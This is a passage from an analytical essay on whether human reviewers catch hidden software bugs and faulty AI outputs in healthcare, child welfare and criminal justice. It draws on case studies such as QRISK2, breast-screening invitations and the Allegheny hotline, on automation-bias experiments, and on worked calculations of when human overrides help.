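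There was also a real but much smaller fault. In 2009 researchers began a trial called AgeX to test whether it helps to screen women slightly younger or older than usual. For each batch, new code randomly selected whether to add women aged 47 to 49 or women aged 71 to 73. The code subtracted 70 from the year of the batch's "selection date", which staff typed in, and treated anyone born before the resulting year as part of the older added group.

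The error affected batches that ran over the new year. Suppose a woman born on 15 December 1945 was due for screening on 1 December 2015. She was 69, so she was entitled to an ordinary invitation. But if staff had entered a January 2016 date for her batch, the code calculated 2016 − 70 = 1946 and classed her as one of the older extras. If the batch was then assigned the younger extras instead, she got no invitation.

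The company that maintained the software had questioned this use of the date in 2009. The official in charge of the product told it to carry on, although people knew that screening units entered the date in different ways. So some people knew about the fault, though it was hidden from the women and most of the staff.

The review estimated that about 5,000 women over nine years had missed an invitation they should have received. It attributed most of these missed invitations to staff making mistakes with two awkward computer systems, and to delays during which some women passed the age limit. The AgeX code accounted for a small number of them.

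Staff checked each batch by hand before the invitations went out, looking for problems such as duplicate records, which are visible in a list. A woman whom the program has left out isn't on the list, so this kind of check is poorly suited to finding her.

In March 2017 a screening unit in the West Midlands noticed that the program was using only the year of birth and was dropping some women before they turned 71. The unit asked the software supplier, by then Hitachi, to use the full date. Hitachi investigated and replied, correctly, that the program was following the rule it had been set up with. Public Health England found the problem separately at the end of that year, when it looked at data from the whole country, which it had been able to do only since a new system arrived in 2016.

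The agency then made the opposite mistake and treated a correct program as faulty. The researchers running the AgeX trial told it that the code matched the way the screening programme worked, and one of its quality-assurance leads gave similar advice. The agency relied instead on the 2013 sentence and wrote to 195,565 women. A false alarm about a bug can also do harm, especially when a minister announces it, as happened here. Many of the women who answered a later survey had been anxious or angry, and some who had developed breast cancer wondered whether an earlier screening would have spared them harsh treatment.

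### Arkansas's home-care hours

In Arkansas, officials had taken away the reviewer's power to change the result. Until 2016, nurses visited disabled people who received home care from the state and used their own judgement to recommend how many hours each person needed. The state then brought in an algorithm. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but the answers put the person into a category that fixed the hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

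Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people on low incomes, sued the state. The lawsuit revealed that the company that installed the algorithm had used a version that ignored diabetes-related problems. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care, usually too few. Even without these errors, the algorithm would have cut some people's care.

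A reviewer with discretion might well have caught this kind of error. Losing 24 hours of care a week is much more obvious than losing three points on a heart-risk score, and a nurse who knew that a patient was no better would have had good reason to object. But a nurse who still had discretion might have assumed that the algorithm was just strict, and restored the hours only for that patient. The faults came to light because the lawyers could make the state explain how the program worked.

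### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Software that reads scans or laboratory tests is closer to diagnosis itself, and the best public evidence of bugs in it comes from recalls in the United States. In a recall, the maker may only have to correct the product rather than take it back. Most such devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't require a new trial in patients.

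Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical testing averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for devices with some testing. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures, but other researchers using similar data have found broadly similar rates.

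Many of these recalls had nothing to do with hidden bugs. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, went through the reasons for 113 recalls of 40 devices, and these include a probe handle that might crack and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. But they classed 85 of the 113 as software problems, and some of their examples fit the definition well:

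- An imaging system could flip pictures left to right.
- A program for comparing a patient's scans could bring up somebody else's.
- A device displayed the wrong default reference ranges, which tell a doctor whether a result is normal.
- A program that made measurements from video included frames it should have left out.

A reviewer's chances of catching these errors would vary a lot. A radiologist would usually notice a flipped chest X-ray because the heart is on the wrong side, but a flipped image of a knee looks like the other knee. A reviewer may notice that a scan belongs to somebody else if the name is on the screen or the patient has had an operation that the scan doesn't show. If the reference range is wrong, the doctor compares a correct number with a false standard, and may have no way to notice unless she remembers the right range.

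It is often impossible to tell a bug from a model error in these records. One of the devices in Lin's list had "low sensitivity", which could mean that a programmer made a mistake or the model was never very good. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that the stated cause of 68 of 162 recalls was "software design", which could cover either. In another 37, the manufacturer was still investigating. The stated causes come mainly from the manufacturers, although the FDA checks their reasoning.

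The records also contain little information about who noticed the problem. Hospitals and manufacturers both send reports of adverse events to a public FDA database. Lin's team found 489 reports there, including 30 of injuries and one of a death, but they concerned only 36 of the 691 devices in the study. Of the 40 recalled devices, 26 had no reports. So either the makers discovered most of these problems themselves, or users complained to them directly and the complaints never reached the database.

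The most recent count, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), covers 903 devices. Makers recalled 43 of them, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. Ten devices had reports of doubtful or unexpected output, so people do sometimes notice when a result looks wrong.

The median of 458 days isn't comparable to the seven years it took to find the QRISK2 bug, because many of the devices were new. A device that went on sale in 2022 could not have had a seven-year-old bug by August 2024, when the study ended. Most bugs that take as long to find as the QRISK2 one would not have been discovered yet.

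### Faults that never become public

| System | Fault | Duration | Human review | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Diagnosis codes missing or wrongly matched | 2009 to 2016 | GPs saw scores in consultations, but not the patients whom record searches missed | TPP, by a route it hasn't made public |
| Breast-screening invitations | Wrong birth-year limit in some trial batches | 2009 to about 2018 | Staff checked each batch by hand | The supplier queried it in 2009; Public Health England found it in national data in 2017 |
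| Arkansas home care | Diabetes problems left out, cerebral palsy mishandled | From 2016 until the lawsuit | Nurses did the assessments but couldn't change the hours | Lawyers for the people affected |
| Recalled AI devices | Mixed, most often software | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall | Varies by device | Seldom public |

These cases reflect badly on reviewers, as the parole cases did, but they are a very skewed sample. If a radiologist notices that new software is flipping images, she calls the supplier, the supplier sends out a correction, and nobody writes a report for Parliament. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the makers hadn't labelled as recalls, and many faults that users spotted early may have been fixed in such updates.

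Suppose hospitals install software with 100 hidden bugs. Reviewers notice 80 of them within weeks, and the suppliers correct them. The other 20 last for years, and five of those eventually become public. Reviewers missed all five, so someone who studied only those cases might conclude that review is useless, even though it caught 80% of the bugs. The five public cases could look the same if reviewers had caught only 10 of the 100.

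The sample also omits bugs that nobody has ever found, which are failures of review too. It therefore contains only faults that escaped reviewers for a long time but that someone eventually found, usually with better data or more power to ask questions than a doctor has in a ten-minute appointment.

These cases therefore show that reviewers sometimes miss a fault for years, even when thousands of them are looking at its results, but not how often that happens. To measure that, researchers have to plant wrong outputs and count how many the reviewers notice.

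## Whether a reviewer notices a faulty output

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally ran something close to that experiment. In August 2016 it introduced a risk score for its child-welfare hotline, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The county disclosed the fault and let researchers compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Their results are the best evidence for the third premise of the hidden-bug argument, that a reviewer will notice some of the wrong outputs a bug causes. Experiments in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice are mostly less encouraging.

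### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone calls the hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, the law requires the county to investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse. A call worker decides whether it should investigate the rest. The software used county records to estimate how likely each child was to be removed from home and how likely to be the subject of another call. It then showed the worker the family's highest result, on a scale from 1 to 20. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", although a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

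The main fault was in the database queries that supplied facts about the family. Some wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look like it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017. They excluded cases in which workers had no choice, which left 11,802 reports.

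Workers were good at recognising dangerous cases whose scores were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited and for 15% of the others in that range. When a case should have had the "mandatory" label, workers were about equally likely to send it for investigation whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

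Workers did less well when the score was too high. They resisted the mandatory label more often when it was a mistake, but still investigated 57% of those cases, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. Below the top of the scale, they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high.

The workers could have produced much of this pattern without noticing that the scores were wrong. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 13, but their correct scores are 13 and 19. The second family has a worse record, and a worker who reads it will be more likely to send an investigator, even if she never looks at the score. But workers in general didn't ignore the scores. After the software arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that should have been mandatory, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. They seem to have combined the score with what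 they already knew, which protected many children from the fault.

There is no sign that any worker realised the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the screen had listed the facts behind each score, which implies that the workers didn't detect it.

The workers could do this well because they had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's database, where the history was still correct. They had also done the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most, because nobody assigned the wrong scores at random. Workers hired after the software arrived might not do as well.

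Dutch probation officers using OxRec also knew the facts about the person, but they had to judge whether a percentage was right, whereas the Allegheny worker only had to decide whether to send someone to the house.

Reviewers may also be better at catching the kind of error that worries them. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations containing clerical mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh and to follow ones that were too lenient for violent crimes. Allegheny's workers were better at catching scores that were too low, perhaps because they were most afraid of leaving a child in danger.

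### Wrong advice given to doctors on purpose

In an experiment, researchers can choose which outputs are wrong instead of reconstructing what happened afterwards, as they had to in Allegheny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying what a breast image shows. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

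| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Long (over 15 years on average) | 5 | 82% | 46% |

These radiologists could see the whole image, so they had the information they needed to reject a wrong suggestion. Even so, the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions correctly. Part of the gap between the two columns probably comes from right suggestions helping radiologists who would otherwise have been wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns that the figures don't carry over directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated.

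*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Long experience may therefore fully protect readers against some false alarms, although each group was very small.

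*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI system for lung disease was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In only 12 of those did a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue under a microscope, lose accuracy by adopting the wrong answer. The pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, since in some of those readings they may have been wrong on their own. The errors were also the system's own, and some may have been obvious to a specialist.

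In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of a consistent error, which is more like a hidden bug. In their study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built biased models, one of which gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models cut accuracy by 11.3 points.

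Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured map of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For a biased model, the map might highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density. The maps didn't help clinicians recover from the model's errors, even though such a highlight should have been a strong clue. Each clinician also saw only six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), so few of them could have learned that the model diagnosed pneumonia in every old patient.

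### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis, unlike software that only marks an X-ray. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

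The wrong recommendations did more harm than those averages suggest, because half of the recommendations in the affected group were sound. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the affected group was right in only about 62% of the faulty ones. The medical digest NEJM Clinician reported that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so some doctors never saw the errors. The model is now old, but a newer one wouldn't necessarily make planted errors easier to catch.

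A follow-up trial in 2026 used ChatGPT-5.1 and gave all 72 doctors three wrong recommendations out of six. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. So doctors can do better when something directs their attention to a doubtful answer. But the warning came from other software, and the hidden-bug argument depends on a reviewer noticing the fault without one.

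Doctors who answer a question before seeing an AI's advice can compare the advice with their own answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer first, then showed them an AI answer with citations. In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%).

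Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. However, the doctors rated the citations themselves, and those the AI had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support in them. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

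Reviewers also miss many errors when their only task is to check a draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-written messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and noticed missing information about as often as false statements.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested most directly whether reviewers notice faulty outputs, and concluded that physicians may have difficulty detecting malfunctions in diagnostic AI. Making the physicians form their own assessment didn't improve their oversight. Hospitals and software developers may be better able to find faults, because they can look at many cases at once and aren't treating patients under time pressure.

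### Why reviewers miss wrong outputs

One reason reviewers miss faulty outputs is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it fails to flag. Psychologists first described it in aviation. A pilot makes an error of commission by acting on a false alarm despite normal instrument readings, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem because no alarm sounded. A doctor makes an error of omission if she doesn't examine part of an X-ray because the software marked nothing there.

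Hard tasks and time pressure worsen automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, as risk scores usually are. The registration of the Pakistani trial, reproduced by MedPath, also mentions tiredness, pressure to be efficient and the feeling of sharing responsibility with the machine.

People can also trust software too little, especially after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied this distrust in forecasting, such as predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested, and have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where someone could in principle know the right answer at the time. Parole decisions involve forecasting, while most diagnoses are tasks of the second kind. But a parole board that distrusts every score won't necessarily notice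 a faulty one, because it will reject sound scores too.

Anchoring is a more specific problem, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have already seen, even if they know it may be wrong. Suppose a probation officer would have put a man's risk at 30%, but she first sees the software's estimate of 50% and settles on 40%. She disagrees with the software by 10 points instead of 20, so she has less reason to suspect a fault. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* describes a similar risk when a teacher sees "AI content: 87%" before reading an essay, because the figure looks precise and authoritative.

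Rare faults are harder to notice than common ones. When people search for something that seldom appears, they get used to finding nothing and miss more of it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect in people who labelled data. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. Combining more people's judgements didn't help in that study, because most of them missed the same kind of thing.

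For this reason, the experiments above may slightly overstate how often reviewers notice faulty outputs. In Dratsch's main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in the language-model trials 50% were. A hidden bug may affect 1% of cases or fewer, so a reviewer may see hundreds of sound outputs before a faulty one. But a doctor with a real patient has more at stake than a volunteer with an invented one, and may check more carefully.

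Finally, reviewers need feedback to learn when to be suspicious. People rely less on a system after seeing it make the same mistake repeatedly, but with heart-risk and parole scores, reviewers learn the outcomes late or never. Meanwhile, the software looks reliable because no problems are visible.

### How often a suspicion would be right

A reviewer can catch more faulty outputs by querying more outputs, but she will then query more sound ones too. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from background noise. The theory treats separately how well a reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily she raises a query.

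Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs and a bug has made 1% of them faulty, which is 100. Reviewers flag 40% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones. They therefore raise

0.40 × 100 = 40 correct flags and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones.

Only 40 of the 535 flags, about 7.5%, are on faulty outputs, and the reviewers miss the other 60 faulty outputs. The reviewers are eight times as likely to flag a faulty output as a sound one, but most of their flags are false because sound outputs are so much more common.

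The usual measure of how well someone tells the two apart is d′ ("d-prime"). It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Here d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39. If reviewers become stricter or more lenient but d′ stays the same, the results change as follows.

| Reviewers | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
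|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to flag | 17 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 15% |
| As in the example | 40 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 7.5% |
| Quick to flag | 80 of 100 | about 2,880 of 9,900 | 2.7% |

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical moves them to a lower row of the table, where they catch more faulty outputs but also have to look into thousands of sound ones. To flag more faulty outputs without flagging more sound ones, they need better evidence about each case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether the clues are available to a reviewer in time from whether she can recognise them.

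Real reviewers may do considerably worse than this example. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets on skin cancer, colonoscopy, rearrest, fake videos and other subjects. When the AI contradicted someone's first answer, people rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right, which gives a d′ of only about 0.43. Many participants were members of the public rather than professionals, and the advice contained ordinary model errors. Still, the result shows why a high rate of rejecting wrong advice is poor evidence that reviewers can recognise it.

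Suppose that 50 doctors share the 10,000 cases equally. Each sees about two faulty outputs and makes about 11 flags, and on average fewer than one of those flags is correct. No doctor could tell from this that the software had a bug. If someone collected all the flags and sorted them by type of patient, the bug might be obvious, because doctors would have flagged 40% of outputs in the affected group and 5% elsewhere. But if doctors correct cases without recording that they did, there are no flags to collect.

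### Gross faults and small shifts

Whether a reviewer notices a bug depends more on how much it changes each output than on how many outputs it affects. Suppose a reviewer estimates each person's risk before looking at the score. Her estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall within 10 points of the correct score. She questions any score more than 20 points from her estimate.

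She queries about 5% of scores when the software is working, 84% of scores that a bug has raised by 30 points, and 7% of scores that a bug has raised by only five points, about the average shift in OxRec. Over 200 cases affected by the five-point bug, she would make about 15 queries instead of nine, a difference she could easily attribute to an unusual run of people.

A reviewer could easily detect a five-point error across many cases. If she wrote down her own estimates for 100 affected people and averaged their differences from the software's scores, chance would normally move that average by only about one point. But reviewers rarely keep such records, and the method fails if their own estimates are also too high or too low on average.

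Anchoring can keep a reviewer from noticing even a large error. If she sees the score first and moves her estimate halfway towards it, every disagreement shrinks by half. With the same 20-point rule, she would query a score that was 30 points too high only 16% of the time instead of 84%.

### Which hidden bugs a case reviewer can catch

A reviewer has a good chance of catching a bug if it produces a plainly wrong result in a single case and she has some other way to know what the result should be. Examples include a flipped chest X-ray, the largest cuts to home care in Arkansas, and a wrong release date in Washington State if staff also calculate the date by hand.

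Allegheny's fault was harder to recognise, but workers could still limit the harm by deciding from the correct records they had. This benefit of human review doesn't depend on anyone noticing the bug. However, an unnoticed fault can go on affecting other cases, including any in which the worker is too busy to open the records.

Reviewers are unlikely to catch a wrong weight, a swapped formula or a missing diagnosis code that changes a score by a few points, and more experience or effort wouldn't help much. They can't catch an error if the case never reaches them, as with the women whom the breast-screening software left out.

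The third premise is therefore true of gross faults that reach a well-informed reviewer, and mostly false of small, consistent ones.

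## Whether human corrections outweigh human mistakes

The fourth premise of the hidden-bug argument is that a reviewer's corrections do more good than her mistakes do harm. The argument needs this premise because a reviewer who can correct a wrong output can also change a right one. Whether the premise is true depends on how often she overturns wrong outputs, how often she overturns right ones, and how many outputs are wrong.

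### The break-even error rate

Grove and Meehl's calculation about disagreements between experts and formulas also applies to overrides. If the output is yes or no and all errors are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a version of this rule for software that is more accurate than its user. If the user overrides the software only when her own judgement differed from its output, the two together are more accurate than either alone exactly when most of her overrides are right.

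Suppose the software handles 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. A reviewer overturns 30% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. She is six times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, but she corrects 300 errors and introduces 450, because there are nine times as many right outputs. Then a bug flips 10% of the software's outputs at random. It spoils 900 right outputs and corrects 100 wrong ones, which raises the software's errors from 1,000 to 1,800.

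| | Working software | Software with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Right outputs | 9,000 | 8,200 |
| Wrong outputs she corrects (30%) | 300 | 540 |
| Right outputs she spoils (5%) | 450 | 410 |
| Effect of her review | 150 more errors | 130 fewer errors |

She breaks even at the error rate e where her corrections equal her mistakes:

0.30 × e = 0.05 × (1 − e)

e = 0.05 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 14.3%

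The working software is wrong less often than that, and the buggy software is wrong more often. If the bug is present for a share s of the time, her review corrects more mistakes than it adds overall when 130 × s is greater than 150 × (1 − s), so s must be more than 150 ÷ 280, or about 54%.

A smaller bug might never justify her review. If it flips a fraction f of outputs, the error rate rises from 10% to 10% + 80% × f, which exceeds 14.3% only when f is above about 5.4%. If the bug flips 2% of outputs, her review does net harm even if the bug is always present.

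The reviewer's break-even point depends only on the ratio between the rates at which she overturns wrong outputs and right ones. If she is six times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, she breaks even when one output in seven is wrong. More accurate software requires a more selective reviewer. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, she would have to be 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one to break even.

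### If noticing a bug leads to its repair

So far the reviewer has corrected individual cases and left the bug in place. Now suppose that the software handles 10,000 cases a month and that, without reviewers, somebody would find the bug after two years. If reviewers don't help find it sooner, they prevent 130 errors in each of those 24 months and cause 150 in every month without the bug. Their review then reduces total errors only if a bug like this appears at least once every 45 months.

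If the reviewers' complaints get the bug repaired after six months, the hospital also avoids 18 months of buggy software. Each of those months has 1,150 errors (the working software's 1,000 plus the reviewers' net 150) instead of 1,800. Review then prevents 6 × 130 + 18 × 650 = 12,480 errors in total, which offsets the harm from about 83 months of reviewing sound software, so one such bug every nine years would be enough.

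This is probably the best case for the fourth premise, but it depends on someone collecting the complaints and acting on them. Years of review led to no known repair in OxRec or QRISK2. Officials in Washington State confirmed the fault, then left it in place for three years.

### When one error is worse than another

The rule that most overrides must be right also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose that missing a cancer is ten times as bad as calling back a healthy woman for more tests. A reviewer who changes "clear" to "call back" then does good on average if she is right more than 1 time in 11. If she changes "call back" to "clear", she must be right more than 10 times in 11. A hospital that only lets her change "clear" to "call back" could therefore gain from her review even if most of her overrides are wrong.

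Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an outside evaluation found that only 12% of the model's alerts were for patients who had sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time, but she would still have done more harm than good if missing a case is more than about seven times as bad as checking a patient needlessly.

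Parole has no agreed ratio for weighing new crimes against needless imprisonment. People who care most about preventing new crimes will want a board to override low risk scores freely, and people who care most about preventing needless imprisonment will want the opposite.

### How often doctors' corrections are right

Campagner and colleagues also collected results from seven medical studies in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows how often clinicians corrected wrong AI answers, how often they replaced right ones with wrong ones, and the AI error rate at which the number of corrections would have equalled the number of new mistakes.

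| Task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | AI's error rate | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 86% | 11% | 22% | 12% |
| Bowel lesions on video | 42% | 5% | 27% | 12% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 63% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 39% | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 66% | 20% | 20% | 23% |
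| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 49% | 16% | 17% | 25% |
| Heart tracings | 29% | 17% | 30% | 38% |

The clinicians improved on the AI in the first three studies and made its results worse in the other four. In the bleeding study, they corrected 414 wrong answers and changed 702 right ones to wrong ones. The first three studies were also the ones in which clinicians working alone were more accurate than the AI, though by only about one percentage point for spinal fractures.

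Five of the seven studies used simulated AI. In the two that used a real system, clinicians improved on the AI. This is mildly encouraging, but those systems were wrong more than a fifth of the time, and the same clinicians would find it harder to improve on a more accurate one.

### Larger reviews of people working with AI

Most experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, which tests whether the AI helps them. The fourth premise concerns whether human review improves on the AI's decisions, so testing it requires comparing people who have AI with the AI alone.

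*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

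The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The analysis also leaves out papers that haven't been peer reviewed, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones.

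These averages cover very different tasks, from diagnosis to writing. They don't show that reviewers always make accurate software's results worse, but someone who expects a particular reviewer to improve the software's results needs evidence from that reviewer's task.

### Mammography trials

MASAI, the largest trial of doctors working with AI, randomized 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do with AI.

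*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

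MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists corrected more of the AI's errors than they introduced. It does show that a screening programme can reduce human reading by almost half without finding fewer cancers. It therefore supports using AI while keeping some radiologists, but is weak evidence for having a person check everything.

### Doctors with language models

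*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a 2023 language model, had a median score of 76% for their reasoning, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little from using it because they asked it poor questions or dismissed advice that contradicted their first idea, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

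A more structured arrangement worked better. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians used either ordinary reference sources or a custom version of GPT. When clinicians worked with the model, each assessed the case separately, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who gave their opinion first averaged 82%, those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, and those without AI averaged 75%. The model alone scored 90%. The difference between the model and the clinicians using it could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the clinicians improved its answers.

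Language models may help more with choosing a treatment than with diagnosing a disease. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 doctors in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

Doctors can also lose accuracy by giving good advice too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of them, yet giving them its results didn't improve their average accuracy. A radiologist who discounts every AI result is partly protected against bugs, but she is also less likely to correct her own mistakes when the AI is right.

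### Judges who override a risk score

The best study of overrides in criminal justice concerns bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

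Some judges may override the algorithm only because they want to release more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have led to 14 such failures, the judge's choices led to two extra failures.

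The selective labels problem arises here too, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody observed what they would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from people whom more lenient judges released.

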